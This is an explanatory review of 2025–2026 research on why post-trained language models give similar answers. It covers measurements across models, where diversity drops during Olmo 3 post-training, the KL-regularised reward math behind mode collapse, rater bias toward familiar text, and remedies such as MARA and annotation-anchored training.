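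Each model answered each request 50 times, and in 79% of these sets the answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a page about success and wealth, although the same company makes both.

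In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each, and allowed only one word in reply. The models range from GPT-3.5 to recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two answers count as the same only if the words match, apart from plurals and spelling variants, so the comparison doesn't use embeddings.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
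|---|---|---|
| A tree | oak | 95% |
| A tool | hammer | 95% |
| A flower | rose | 92% |
| A painter | Picasso | 59% |
| Any word | serendipity | 46% |
| A virtue | honesty | 23% |

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same alternative. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

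Models mostly kept their favourite answers when Parikh dropped the one-word rule, which might have pushed them towards the most obvious answer. Oak stayed at about 95% and rose fell only from 93% to 85%, although van Gogh replaced Picasso. People say "oak" too, but the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which records of human answers exist. Word frequency doesn't explain the pattern either. If models picked from the same answers in proportion to how common each word is, the favourite would have an average share of 12%, but the actual average was 63%.

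The census also gives each model a score, which is essentially the average of −log₂ p over its answers, where p is an answer's share among the answers of all the other models. An answer scores 1 bit if half of the other models' answers match it, and 5 bits if one in 32 do. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the highest, 5.30. A high score can come partly from mistakes, such as Phi-4's answer of "barometer" for a kind of weather. Later releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen tended to conform more than earlier ones, while the fifth generation of Claude reversed that trend.

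### How much similarity to expect

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object to the comparison with random pairs. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to one request that express different ideas, such as the metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief.

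They measured this on answers that Jiang's team shared with them. In one version of the measurement, a language model sorted the answers by idea, and in the other, an algorithm grouped the answers' embeddings.

| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (language model) | 20% |
| Same request, different groups (embeddings) | 32% |
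| Same request, all pairs, with min-p sampling | 61% |

Much, but not all, of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Pairs in the original study still passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The new baseline may also be too strict, because all its answers come from models and could share a style. Only human answers to the same requests would show whether it is. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

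Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is to the main example, in which Jiang and colleagues plotted 25 models' metaphors about time and saw two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 750 new metaphors from 15 models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% and weavers in 13.6%. In a set of 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

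This corrects the description, but answers dominated by one metaphor are, if anything, more uniform than answers dominated by two. Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny the concentration, but they argue that rarer metaphors do occur, so a better prompt might bring them out. However, many of the rare metaphors come from answers that list several at once. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the variety was equivalent to 1.86 equally common metaphors.

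They also reject the conclusion that the remedy must come from training. Jiang and colleagues tested only one way of adding variety during generation, min-p sampling, and there is little evidence that it adds any. The critics quote their paper's strongly worded call for solutions "at the model training level". A milder version of the paper calls both decoding and training important parts of the solution, so the two teams may not disagree much on this point.

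### Where post-training loses variety

Developers first train a base model to predict text from a huge collection. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning. For the second stage, many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model.

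Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed this process in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks: summaries, code, reasoning, following instructions, stories, and requests that call for opinions or general help. Each model produced 16 outputs per prompt. Four metrics covered different aspects of variety:

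- EAD, the length-corrected version of distinct-n, measures variety of wording.
- The average distance between sentence embeddings measures variety of meaning.
- An NLI score measures how far the outputs contradict one another.
- The Vendi score estimates the number of effectively different outputs, from 1 if all 16 are the same to 16 if they are all unrelated.

The models were trained in three ways. The Think models learned to reason before answering, using examples written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned to answer directly, using training data from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. The table gives the change in variety of meaning as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

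| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The same three training stages reduced variety at different points, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Two closely related teacher models generated all the Think examples, which left little variety for DPO to remove. The broader Instruct examples restored some variety, which DPO then removed. This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiment didn't test it by varying only the data.

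On stories, the Think route made wording more varied but meaning less varied. EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so distinct-n and similar metrics would have shown an improvement. Hiding the reasoning step didn't restore the lost variety. The loss came with some benefit, since a judge model chose the final Think and Instruct stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety on stories but won only about half of its comparisons.

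### Removed errors and real narrowing

A base model's outputs vary partly because many of them are wrong. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among the correct outputs alone, on six tasks where a program can check the answer. The share of real narrowing is

(drop in variety among correct outputs) / (drop in variety among all outputs)

If variety falls from 0.40 to 0.10 across all outputs, and from 0.25 to 0.10 across the correct ones, the drops are 0.30 and 0.15. Half of the overall loss is then a real narrowing of the correct outputs, and the other half comes from removing errors.

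| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Conversation has no fixed set of correct answers, so nobody can do the same calculation for it directly. But some of the variety in a base model's conversation must also come from rambling and irrelevant replies, and losing those would do no harm.

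### Whether the base model already prefers one answer

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that base models learn the preferred answers from their pretraining text, and that post-training reveals and strengthens these preferences rather than creating the sameness. In two other tests of Olmo 3 and the related Tülu 3 models, answers to Jiang's 100 requests were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

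They then fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the topics or comparisons under study. The fine-tuned model still described time as a river more often than as anything else. Adding one example with the favourite comparison for each topic raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%. Adding an example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and 48% of the model's time metaphors were still about rivers.

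Prompts alone produced similar results. A plain request to complete a metaphor about time gave varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, 87% of the Llama base model's answers were about rivers, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's were about thieves. Other topics converged less, and the most common metaphor for nostalgia made up only 16% to 31% of answers.

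These results are compatible with those of Karouzos and colleagues. A base model may have learned how a helpful assistant typically answers, and fine-tuning may make it answer that way every time. But five to seven copies of an implausible time metaphor were enough to make it a favourite, so the claim that fine-tuning can't introduce a new one is too strong. The experiment also used about a thousand examples, whereas Olmo 3's fine-tuning used more than two million.

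Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute the lack of variety more to the example answers used in post-training. These cover a narrower range of content than the web, and maximum likelihood training teaches the model that narrow range along with polite behaviour. Larger models fit the examples more closely, so they should lose more variety. In stories by Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters, variety of content rose with model size before post-training but fell with size afterwards, which counts against the view that scale solves the problem.

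However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model can also be more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

### How a reward concentrates probability

The later stages bring in a mechanism that maximum likelihood training lacks. A reward model, which has learned from people's choices between answers, gives each reply y a score R(y). Reinforcement learning then raises the average score, while a penalty keeps the new model π close to the model it started from, the reference model π_ref:

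goal = average of R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, maximising the reward makes the model collapse. The best strategy is then to give the highest-scoring reply every time.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what perfect training would produce with the penalty in place. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so R(y) − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for every reply. Solving for π gives

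π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two replies, Z cancels:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β]

A small difference in reward therefore becomes an exponential difference in probability. The table uses made-up numbers for three good answers to "What did you do today?"

| Reply | Before | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
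|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I went for a walk | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| I went to the cinema | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| I fixed my bike | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.11 | <0.001 |

With β at 0.01, the cinema reply gets almost all the probability because its reward is 0.05 higher. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two replies start out equally probable, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward reply about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

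If all three rewards were equal, the exponential would be 1 and the probabilities would stay at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for any β. Equal rewards don't cause a collapse by themselves, but they also don't make a good reply more likely if it was rare to begin with. In one test, the researchers rewarded a small Qwen model equally for answering "1" or "2". All but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer, usually "1", which the base model had preferred. Unless the base model hardly ever answered "2", this shift is larger than the formula implies, so the training process itself must have contributed to it.

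### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that part of the problem comes from the people who compare answers, because they systematically favour familiar text, a tendency known from cognitive psychology. They report finding this bias in preference datasets. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the bias can persist among equally correct answers and in a reward model that has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. Collecting more ratings of the same kind therefore wouldn't remove it.

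The bias fits easily into the formula above. Suppose the reward consists of a reply's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity, α × log π_ref(y). Then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

For equally good replies, this has the same effect as decoding whole replies at a temperature of β/(α + β). If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, which raised the stock phrase's probability from 8% to 43% in the earlier example with one stock phrase and a hundred specific replies. If α equals 3β, the temperature is 0.25, and the probability would rise from 8% to 98%.

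So a mild preference for the familiar can narrow a model's replies in training, as a cautious search does in decoding, though the two favor different replies. Raters would probably mark down "I don't know" as unhelpful, so training would favor the most familiar of the helpful replies. This would explain how the same training could remove the old stock phrases and yet make replies similar in a new way.

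### The reward model and the reference reply

The reward model has replaced the reference reply as the standard for a good answer. It can give high scores to many different replies to the same message. But both methods score one reply at a time, so varying the replies can't raise the average score. In the table above, a model that always gives the cinema reply gets an average reward of 0.85, and mixing in any of the other replies lowers it.

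A reward model also has to rank replies that people like equally well, and small errors can then change the ranking. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. Scores from reward models and judge models agreed less with the average human rating when only answers of similar quality were compared. Some of that drop is inevitable, because similar ratings leave little variation to predict. Still, with a small β, even an arbitrary difference in reward between two equally good replies can determine which one the language model gives.

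Neither mechanism can explain the losses during supervised fine-tuning, which comes before any rewards or comparisons. The Think models lost 66 points before reinforcement learning, 62 of them during supervised fine-tuning. Parikh likewise found that fine-tuning was the largest single step towards the answers that other models give. The formula also describes perfect training, while real training stops earlier. The Think models regained a little variety during reinforcement learning, even though Olmo 3 used no KL penalty at that stage.

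### Stories, word lists and conversation

Most of this evidence comes from single requests, and little of it from conversation of the kind that the early systems learned from.

| Study | What the models wrote |
|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Answers to requests from chat logs, often creative writing |
| Parikh | One-word answers |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Metaphors, with a re-analysis of answers to Jiang's requests |
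| Fortier and colleagues | Metaphors and answers to Jiang's requests |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Summaries, code, reasoning, stories and answers to chat requests |
| Springer and colleagues | Stories and answers to chat requests |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Digits, creative answers to chat requests, and molecules |

The clearest result from everyday dialogue comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that Llama 2's five replies to the same message had only 2.33 different meanings on average. This is low diversity per message, but Llama 2 is an older model.

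There is less evidence on the original complaint that models give the same reply to different messages. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Robert Kirk and colleagues in which learning from human feedback reduced variety among replies to different inputs as well as among replies to the same input. Parikh mentions a study that found that six models share one template for expressing empathy. A template that suits any sad message comes close to the old definition of a generic reply, even if each version mentions the particular loss.

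### Remedies for post-trained models

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request, such as asking for something original or telling the model to avoid what most language models would write. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers about doubled. They didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

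Asking a model for several answers at once produces more variety on simple questions. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, one answer from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 6% of the possibilities, and a list of up to ten covered 48%. Ten different correct answers could have covered at most 61%. For stories, Springer and colleagues found that having a model write several at once made them more varied, but still less varied than the base models' stories.

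Another approach changes the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which leaves poor replies alone and adjusts the reward of every reply y above a quality threshold to

R(z) + β × [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Here z is the good reply that the reference model finds most probable. The rarer a good reply was under the reference model, the larger its bonus, and under the formula for perfect training all good replies end up equally likely. In the example with β at 0.1, the reward stays at 0.80 for the walk and about 0.85 for the cinema, and rises to 0.89 for the bike, so each gets a third of the probability. This removes the collapse, although people don't give all good answers equally often.

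A test of MARA used creative requests and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Quality was measured by a reward model that took no part in training. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning methods.

| Training | Quality | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
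| MARA, KL reversed | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Reversing the two models in the KL penalty gave the best quality and the most distinct answers, a gain of 0.74 over RLOO with a standard error of about 0.25 on each figure. Embedding diversity didn't recover, so MARA helps by one measure of meaning but not the other.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. If two equally good outcomes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a reward of 1 becomes about 1.1 for the common one and 10 for the rare one. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise directly, alongside usefulness.

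Springer and colleagues' method, annotation-anchored training, starts before post-training. The model learns from documents that each begin with a short description of their content, such as the topic, the type of text and the people in it, so it learns to write a description and then a matching text. During fine-tuning, the example answers also come with descriptions, but the model isn't trained to predict those descriptions. It therefore learns how to answer well without learning the examples' narrow choice of content.

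The model first samples a description and then writes a reply that fits it. The description serves the same purpose as the latent variable z in older dialogue models, but it is in plain words and the decoder can't easily ignore it. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. Variety was also higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on three other benchmarks, including one of real chat requests, and it improved with model size. But the descriptions have to be in the original training text, so a developer can't simply add the method to a finished model.
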